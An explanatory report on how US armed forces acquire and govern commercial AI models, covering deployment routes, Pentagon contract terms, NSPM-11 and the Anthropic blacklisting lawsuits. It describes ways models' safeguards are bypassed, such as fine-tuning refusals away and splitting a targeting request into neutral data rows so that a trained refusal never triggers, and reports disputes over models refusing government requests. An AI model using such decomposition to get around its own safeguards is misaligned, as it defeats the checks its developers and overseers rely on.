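# How the transfer of civilian AI models into military systems is governed

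## What does it mean to move a civilian AI model into a military system?

Armed forces now use AI models that technology companies built for civilian customers. In the United States the most visible case is GenAI.mil, an online platform that the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War) launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini, and in August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A month later a senior Pentagon official said the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). ChatGPT is on the platform for document-heavy unclassified work such as planning, logistics and administration.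 The Pentagon also has commercial models on its classified networks, where staff do more sensitive work, including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to The Jerusalem Post.

All these products are built on foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which for practical purposes are the model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Someone who only has an account with the supplier can do neither, and instead sends text to the supplier's computers and gets text back. Much of what follows depends on who holds the weights.

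After the first round of training, developers train a model further so that its behaviour fits what they and their customers want. This is called alignment training. Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably does what its developers and legitimate users intend, including when nobody is watching. The most visible result of alignment training is refusal, which is when a model declines to carry out a request. A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports an example in which the consumer version of ChatGPT was asked to help prioritise targets for drone strikes and answered that it could not provide a scheme for that.

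Refusal and alignment are different. A model that refuses half of its users' requests may still get the other half wrong. A military customer can reasonably want fewer refusals without losing reliability, but whether it can have both is an empirical question.

The usage policy is the supplier's set of written terms on what customers may do with the model, and it has no effect on the weights.

### One model, a hospital and a headquarters

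A dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. Foundation models are dual-use in an unusually strong sense, because the two uses can be almost the same task. For example, a hospital and a divisional headquarters might buy the same model. Each morning, the hospital uses it to summarise the night's notes, flag patients who are getting worse and draft a schedule for the operating theatres. The headquarters uses it to summarise the night's reports, flag units that are short of fuel and draft a schedule for the convoys. Nobody has had to change the weights. If the headquarters then asks for a schedule of air strikes, the task still requires much the same skill, but the input data and what people do with the answer are different.

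This makes it hard to draw the line inside the model. A refusal that is sensible for the general public can get in the way of an institution with good reasons to ask. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the episode. The order, a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's attempt to exclude the company from defence work, is also the best public record of how a commercial model works, technically and contractually, once a military has it.

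### Four routes into military use

In the simplest arrangement, the supplier keeps the model's weights on servers it operates in a government cloud, and military staff log in to use the model. The Pentagon grades such clouds by "Impact Level". The models on GenAI.mil have cleared Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data. Level 6 covers classified data and Level 7 covers the most secret data, as DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explains.

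Hosting can extend to classified work too. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for classified environments in which OpenAI runs and can update the protective software, including classifiers, which are programs that check whether a use crosses the company's red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part. OpenAI also says it will not supply models without safety training or put models on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field. This is a supplier's description of its own contract, and outsiders can check little of it. When The Intercept obtained the classified-deployment version of the contract through a lawsuit, the government had blacked out all the text in the section on testing and refining models for the Pentagon.

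A supplier can instead hand over a copy of the model, which then runs on a classified network cut off from the internet. The Pentagon has used one such set of models, Anthropic's Claude Gov for national security customers, since March 2025. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. The installed model doesn't take updates as ordinary software does, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test the replacement before they approve it.

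These findings rest on Anthropic's own evidence, but the Pentagon had strong reason to contest them, because it had justified excluding Anthropic partly by the danger that the company might disable or change Claude during a military operation. In court, the Pentagon's lawyers backed away from that claim. They kept the narrower claim that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it, which is the only time a supplier could do so on this route.

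An integrator is a company that builds another company's model into a military system. The best-known integrator for Claude is Palantir, a defence software firm that hosted the model inside secure military networks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software. By her account, which is an outsider's, Claude in early 2026 worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

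Keeping a model away from weapons depends largely on choices about the product around it. The integrator who builds that product decides which data reach the model, which standing instructions precede each question, and what happens to the answer. The integrator can also replace the model. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple, but Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating", and the magazine expected retraining people to take much longer than the swap.

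An integrator also stands between the supplier and the armed forces in other ways. The Pentagon's platform partners were the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Information also passes through integrators. An Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and the Pentagon later cited this "questioning" as a reason for distrust. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubted Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. The Pentagon identified no step that Anthropic had taken to stop the use. A supplier that learns of a military use only through an integrator is in a poor position even to ask about it.

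The remaining route does not need the supplier's cooperation. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an army can take a copy without asking or telling the developer, whatever the licence terms. The Pentagon has lately been pursuing open models through agreements with developers. Reflection, which DW describes as a startup making powerful open-source AI, is among the eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. In remarks quoted by DefenseScoop, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called open source a new effort for the department and presented it as a way to avoid dependence on one partner. When a model's weights are published, though, an agreement adds only help and support, because the Pentagon and every other armed force can already download the model.

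Real deployments combine these routes. For example, Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks was both a sealed copy and a component of Palantir's product.

### Where safety can sit

Protection against misuse and error can come from the model's weights, the external safeguards around them, the usage policy, and the user's own rules and supervision. These protections fail in different ways when a model is moved into a military system.

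Alignment training changes a model's weights, so its effects remain when the weights are copied to a sealed network. People can still remove those effects, and the supplier may be the first to do so, at the customer's request. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists as one improvement that the models "refuse less" when handling classified information. The company says they went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it gives no figure for the change in refusals.

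The Pentagon seems to have wanted more than that from OpenAI. A contract document obtained by The Intercept describes "mission models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but now says that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The document is therefore decent evidence of what the Pentagon asked for but poor evidence of what OpenAI delivered.

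External safeguards are protections outside the weights, such as filters, monitoring and account controls. Whoever runs the servers controls them, so they are the protections most likely to be lost when a model is moved. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, as the California court describes it, a much more limited version remains. It records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. Even when the supplier hosts the model, its safeguards may not stay the same. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

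A usage policy still applies on paper after a model is moved into a military system. The policy for the Pentagon's use of Claude was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither enforce these prohibitions by technical means nor see how the Pentagon used the model, so it depended on the Pentagon to comply. OpenAI similarly criticizes its competitors, saying they cut back technical guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI has an interest in making this criticism, but the court's findings support a fair part of it in the case of Claude Gov.

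The remaining protections are those the armed forces apply themselves: law, orders, testing, training, and a person who checks the output before anyone acts on it. Suppliers have little say in these, and they are the only protections that armed forces can apply on every route, if they choose to. Their main weakness is human error. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency of operators to hand too much over to machines, expects the risk to rise for a while when one model replaces another, because staff will keep looking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

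### The same model by each route

Suppose the developer of the imagined hospital model has trained it to refuse to select targets, runs a filter that flags such requests, and bans that use in its policy. A staff officer wants the model to rank forty buildings for air strikes.

The model on the hosted service will probably refuse the officer's request. If it complies, the filter may still flag the request, and the supplier can investigate, tighten the filter or suspend the account, as far as the contract allows. The model on the sealed network may also refuse, unless the supplier trained it not to before delivery. If it complies there, any record stays on the network and the developer does not learn of the request.

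In an integrator's product, the officer may press a button on a map instead of writing to the model. The software then sends the model forty rows of data with an instruction to sort them by three criteria. The request contains no mention of a building or a strike, so the model has little to refuse, and its trained-in protection has no effect even though it is intact. With downloaded weights, the army's own engineers can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data to change its behaviour) until it ranks targets without refusing.

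| Route | Protections that remain | Who can see misuse | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service hosted by the supplier | All four, as far as the contract leaves them in place | The military and, if the contract allows, the supplier | The supplier |
| Copy on a classified network | Trained-in behaviour; a usage policy the supplier cannot check; the military's own rules; filters only if someone installs them there | The military and the contractors who run the network | The supplier until delivery, then whoever controls the installed weights |
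| Part of an integrator's product | As in the two rows above, depending on where the model runs, plus or minus what the integrator builds around it | The integrator and the military; the supplier only if it hosts the model | Whoever controls the weights; the integrator can change everything around them or swap the model |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Trained-in behaviour until someone trains it away; the military's own rules; licence terms that are hard to check | The military | Anyone with a copy, for that copy |

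The table shows what each route makes possible. Armies mostly keep secret how they use these routes, and an army that downloads a model may well supervise it more strictly than an army that rents one.

If the ranking goes through and the top-ranked building turns out to be a hospital, three questions arise. The first is who sets the terms, since the developer had banned this use, the integrator had built the button, and the army considered all of it lawful. The second is what safety remains in a model after somebody has trained it to refuse less, and whether anyone tested for that. The third is who answers for the harm, when the developer could not see the request, the model received only rows of numbers, and the officer saw only a ranked list.

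## What terms does the US military set for the commercial models it buys?

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers of leading foundation models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The CDAO (2025) announced that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself instead of answering one question at a time.

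The Pentagon may have spent far less than the ceiling. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, lists the potential value of OpenAI's agreement as just under $2 million. An amendment has moved the agreement's potential end date from June 2026 to June 2027.

The legal form of a deal determines which terms it must include. Ordinary defence contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defence supplement, which make certain clauses compulsory, including one that obliges a contractor to keep working while a dispute with the government is pending. HigherGov lists OpenAI's deal as an "other transaction agreement". The lawyer Roland Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that such agreements fall outside both sets of rules. The two sides therefore have to negotiate terms that an ordinary contract would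 contain automatically.

### What the suppliers agreed to do

Most of what outsiders know about the agreements comes from more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped bring the suit, hosts the documents. The government blacked out large parts, and The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes what remains.

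The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that range from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military tasks, briefings on its operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. They comment on its AI strategy and join its tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a simulated crisis. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible AI.

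The suppliers advise the Pentagon on how to adopt the products they are selling to it, and they also forecast the risks of those products. The contracts schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" on the grounds that AI developers are good at predicting what the next models will do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies. She wants independent assessors to do the work. The conflict of interest is real, but developers also know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't. The Pentagon could reasonably take their forecasts and pay somebody else to check them. The Intercept mentions no such check in its account of the contract pages, though the redacted passages could include one.

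Later amendments added more deliverables, whose descriptions the government has withheld. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement covers classified networks. Under it, OpenAI places engineers inside the military to help staff install and use the system. These engineers can work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI have no section of that name, but The Intercept is still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the absence does not show that the Pentagon oversees their models less closely.

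Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, thinks the contracts cast doubt on the companies' public red lines. The companies say they will not build autonomous weapons, yet the contracts list "autonomous systems" among the areas in which they will refine their models. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the phrase covers supply drones and software agents as well as weapons, and the public text doesn't specify which the Pentagon meant.

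### The January 2026 memorandum

The prototype agreements left the terms of use to be negotiated with each company. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out terms for all the companies in a memorandum to the department's senior leaders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth ordered the CDAO to arrange deliveries so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. On a sealed classified network, each replacement model has to be tested within those 30 days, and a product like Claude Gov may also need extra training for national security work in that time. A supplier could make the deadline easier to meet by preparing the military version before the public release, but the Pentagon would also have to start its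 own tests early.

The memorandum could also weaken those tests. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", along with the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The board could therefore waive a safety test that only department policy requires.

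Hegseth's reason for the hurry was that he considered moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, say how imperfect it could be, or offer evidence for the comparison.

He is probably right about some uses. If a chatbot that helps staff fill in travel forms is slightly misaligned, the damage is small and somebody will notice. But the same memorandum launches Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Here an unreliable model could get people killed, and the staff relying on it may have only minutes to spot a mistake. The memorandum applies the same judgement to both cases. It also treats speed and alignment as a trade-off, although officers who cannot trust a model will be slowed down by having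 to check everything it produces.

The order that has caused the most trouble with suppliers concerns usage policies. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. If a supplier's policy forbade customers to use its model to rank buildings for air strikes, for example, the ban would not bind the Pentagon under such a clause, provided that the ranking was lawful.

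The 180 days ended on 8 July 2026. After the memorandum came out, a post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, noted that the department had not released the wording. It is unclear whether a standard clause has become public since. Even without a published clause, the Pentagon was asking for essentially the same terms. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, February 2026) reported that it wanted "all lawful uses" of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, which meant that OpenAI could not add its own restrictions. OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept this.

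Civilian purchasing has moved in the same direction. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, has a new clause on large language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. When the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting terms of service or company policy, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A supplier that dislikes the Pentagon's terms may therefore have little more freedom to set its own elsewhere in the government.

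An "any lawful use" clause changes what a supplier may forbid by contract, but it does not change the model's weights. A model that its developer trained to refuse targeting requests will therefore keep refusing them. This helps explain why the Pentagon also took an interest in refusals, as in the disputed OpenAI draft, which included the phrase "minimal refusal rates".

Hegseth did set one condition on how models behave. He barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and gave the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity, which were also to be a primary procurement criterion. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, followed with contract templates on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that buyers must now obtain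 enough information from the contractor to judge whether a language model complies with these principles. Tenaglia acknowledges in the guidance that the amount available will vary, and that companies closer to the original developer can generally supply more. An integrator that resells another company's model may know little about how it was trained. The templates, as Harper describes them, do not require evidence about alignment, and the Pentagon would face the same difficulty if it asked for it.

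### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump set AI policy for the government's national security agencies, including the intelligence agencies, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It has four "pillars". Adoption requires agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Adaptation requires them to adapt commercial or open-source models, and to customise models or build their own where a commercial product is unsuitable. Assurance requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test them. Accountability forbids the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

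The assurance pillar contains the term that matters most to suppliers. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

This rule covers what a supplier can do, whether or not it ever does it. How hard it is to satisfy depends on who holds the weights. Anthropic could satisfy most of it on the Pentagon's sealed networks, where the California court found that the company could not reach or shut down a model after delivery. A company that hosts the model on its own servers can always switch it off, even if a contract forbids it. The rule's wording leaves open whether a contractual promise is enough. If officials accept one, OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement for classified work can continue.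 If they read the rule strictly, OpenAI's power to tighten a filter there on its own authority looks like a power to "degrade" the system.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with the 30-day target. Every new version of a model is a material modification, so the government has to know about it and approve it. But an official with a month to approve a model has little time to find out what the developer has changed, and a board is ready to waive obstacles to approval.

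NSPM-11 requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the four pillars. They may terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers companies that are only subcontractors, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling through an integrator. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires them, for instance to meet operational needs or to keep testing a model. They must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

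#### Steerable and controllable

The memorandum defines its technical terms, which is unusual for a document of this kind. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to take corrective action. Reliability is performing as required under given conditions, and robustness is maintaining performance under varied conditions, including ones outside the intended range.

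None of these is the same as alignment. A steerable model can be given any objective, and the definition does not specify whose objective or whether it is a good one. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could make it more steerable by this standard. Steerability also does not guarantee that a model will keep to its objective when it is not monitored. Controllability is meant to cover that gap by having someone monitor the system and intervene. But because of the ban on supplier interference, on many systems the government has to do this. On Claude Gov, for example, the supplier's safeguard records risk scores that the supplier cannot see. The model is controllable in the memorandum's sense only if military staff read those scores, or have some better way to monitor the model, and have the authority to act on what they find.

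#### What it replaced, and what has happened since

NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. President Biden issued the memorandum in October 2024, and its three aims were American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

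Observers disagree about how much has changed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" and that the new memorandum stresses the right things about testing, steerability and controllability. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) treats the memorandum as one of two directives that mark a more careful approach than the administration first took. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights.

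Each side can find support in the text. It contains a general duty to test and a general duty to hurry, and it leaves the details to orders that agencies had to carry out within 90 or 120 days. These are the ones that bear most directly on commercial models:

| Due in 2026 | Order | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons | The Secretary of War |
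| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | The text names nobody |
| 3 September | Plan for more computing power, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget office |
| 3 October | Revise procurement so that the newest models from several vendors arrive quickly | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies |
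| 3 October | Write a joint strategy for managing AI risks | The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI to the White House | The Pentagon, through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence |
| 3 October | Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies |

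Both dates have passed, and it is not clear which of these orders the agencies have carried out. A lack of public results would not show that they missed the deadlines, because the annex is meant to be secret. The test methods go to the White House for review first, and agencies will publish them only "where appropriate", as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out. Tenaglia's October templates carry out a 2025 executive order and a related memorandum from the White House budget office, not NSPM-11.

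The test methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell what the Pentagon means in practice by a steerable or robust model. They also can't tell whether a supplier has to pass a demanding test or only fill in a form.

### What the Pentagon has bought on these terms

GenAI.mil, the platform for unclassified work, is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in Hegseth's January memorandum. The project aims to give the whole workforce access to leading models "at all classification levels". By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used the platform, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The department also says staff are cutting many tasks "from months to days", but it gives no measurements, and the number of users doesn't measure the quality of the work.

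The agents deserve more attention than the user count because ordinary staff can set them up. An agent on such a platform is typically a model with standing instructions and access to certain files or tools. Vincent reports that ChatGPT on GenAI.mil also lets users make custom versions for tasks they repeat. People who are not AI specialists therefore do a good deal of adaptation without any fine-tuning. Tests of the underlying model before it was added to the platform could not have covered every set of instructions that users have since written.

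On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle was added after the first announcement (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). The eight companies include the leading model developers OpenAI and Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the large cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. All eight agreements are for "lawful operational use", so the principle of the January memorandum now covers the classified networks too.

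The department says it wants several suppliers in order to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one company. Hegseth's memorandum requires program managers to buy systems with open interfaces, so that another firm can replace a component without the original contractor's help. This gives the Pentagon more bargaining power over terms of use, because it can more easily replace a supplier that insists on a restriction.

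Anthropic is missing from both lists. The Pentagon had planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, but the two sides disagreed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In the litigation over Anthropic's removal, the California court ruled against the Pentagon in August 2026, while the federal appeals court in Washington has backed the Pentagon, as Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports.

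### Who owns a model fine-tuned on military data?

When a company's model is fine-tuned on Pentagon data, the result contains something from both. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the original model's numerical weights, so nobody can afterwards separate the company's part from the military's. Engineers can instead leave those weights alone and store the changes in a small additional set, called an adapter. This makes it easier to divide ownership, although an adapter is useless without the model it was made for.

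No general rule appears to set these terms. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide for its contracting officers on intellectual property in AI programmes, as a supplement to the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025). Trope analyses the guide closely. It tells officials to work out early which rights they need to training data, weights and documentation, and then negotiate for them. Its suggested aims include retraining models on new data, letting the government or outside firms modify a system, and transferring it to other agencies or to allies.

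In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Army and Air Force had bought weapon systems without the rights to the technical data they needed to maintain them. For example, the Air Force wanted to maintain its C-17 transport aircraft at government depots, but some of the manufacturer's suppliers declined to hand over the data. These rights matter more with AI, because they also allow the owner to change what the product does.

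Trope counts nine references to retraining in the fifteen-page guide and complains that it leaves open who is to do the retraining. According to the guide, rights to the weights determine the ability to "modify the model's behavior". If a company licensed a model for aerial reconnaissance under a contract that let the Pentagon retrain it without limits, the Pentagon could later retrain it to pick targets for an armed drone, and the company's original restriction might offer little protection. Trope writes for lawyers who advise AI companies and reads the guide with their worries in mind, but the gap also matters to the Pentagon, because a program that fails to secure the right to retrain could be left with a model it cannot adapt to a new threat.

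If the Pentagon buys AI as a service, it never receives the weights, and the question of ownership may not arise.

An early draft of GSA's general clause for its own contracts would have let suppliers keep their underlying systems and base models but given them only a limited licence to use "Custom Developments", according to Subject to Inquiry (2026), a legal blog. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines that term to include modifications and customisation, which would seem to cover fine-tuning. Any rights a supplier acquired in works derived from government data would have passed to the government automatically. The government would also have received an irrevocable licence to use the whole system for any lawful purpose during the contract. GSA revised the clause before it took effect, so the draft is better evidence of what a large federal buyer wanted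 than of what suppliers have accepted.

The Intercept does not report how the parties to the four prototype agreements of 2025 divided these rights. NSPM-11 gives the Pentagon a reason to ask for broad rights, because it directs agencies to share customised models across the national security enterprise where possible, and they can share a supplier's fine-tuned model only if the licence allows it.

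## Can a supplier limit what armed forces do with its model?

According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), four developers signed Pentagon agreements in July 2025, and only Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to keep two bans. The Pentagon responded by excluding the company from defence work. The two lawsuits that followed are the best available test of how far a supplier can limit military use of its models.

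### How the dispute unfolded

Anthropic's terms for defence work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for a long time these bans caused no trouble. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a military target, determines that the criteria for an attack are met, and launches the strike. While both bans were in force, a Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

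The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon, which was planning to put Claude on GenAI.mil, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. From early December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed each other draft contract wording for three months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

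Amodei justified the ban on autonomous warfare by saying that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. He justified the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it preferred another vendor.

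On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier's products from defence systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

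Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The deadline was the next day, and at 3:47 p.m., before it passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation online and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside defence. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

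Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion.

The removal took slightly longer than that. On 10 September, eight days after the limit ran out, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses for intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes Michael as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael negotiated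 against Anthropic and wrote the memorandum that justified its exclusion, so his praise is weak evidence that the replacements are better. The speed of the move matters more, because a supplier's limits have little force against a customer that can replace the supplier in about six months.

### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth invoked two statutes, and a challenge to each has to go to a different court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

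| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Reach | Pentagon contracts for certain national security systems | Information technology across federal procurement |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Known public use before 2026 | None | One, against the company Acronis AG in 2025 |
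| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* documents earlier use. Both statutes allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

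#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In court, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

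Lin did not believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Just after the designation, the department was still pursuing a contract and telling Anthropic "we are very close here". By August, the government was discussing work with Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in § 3252. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that her judgment also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose its AI suppliers.

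#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act. The Act covers the danger that "any person" could sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate" the product, and thereby "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" what it does.

Katsas gave the key verbs their dictionary meanings. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, Anthropic controls how Claude operates by training it not to do certain things, and so withholds some uses from the customer. The court held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it accepted that Anthropic has "noble intentions".

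Anthropic answered that it has no back door or "kill switch" in a deployed model. Katsas replied that the company reshapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". He also pointed to times when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked, and to the dispute over an overseas military operation. According to media reports in the court record, that was the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

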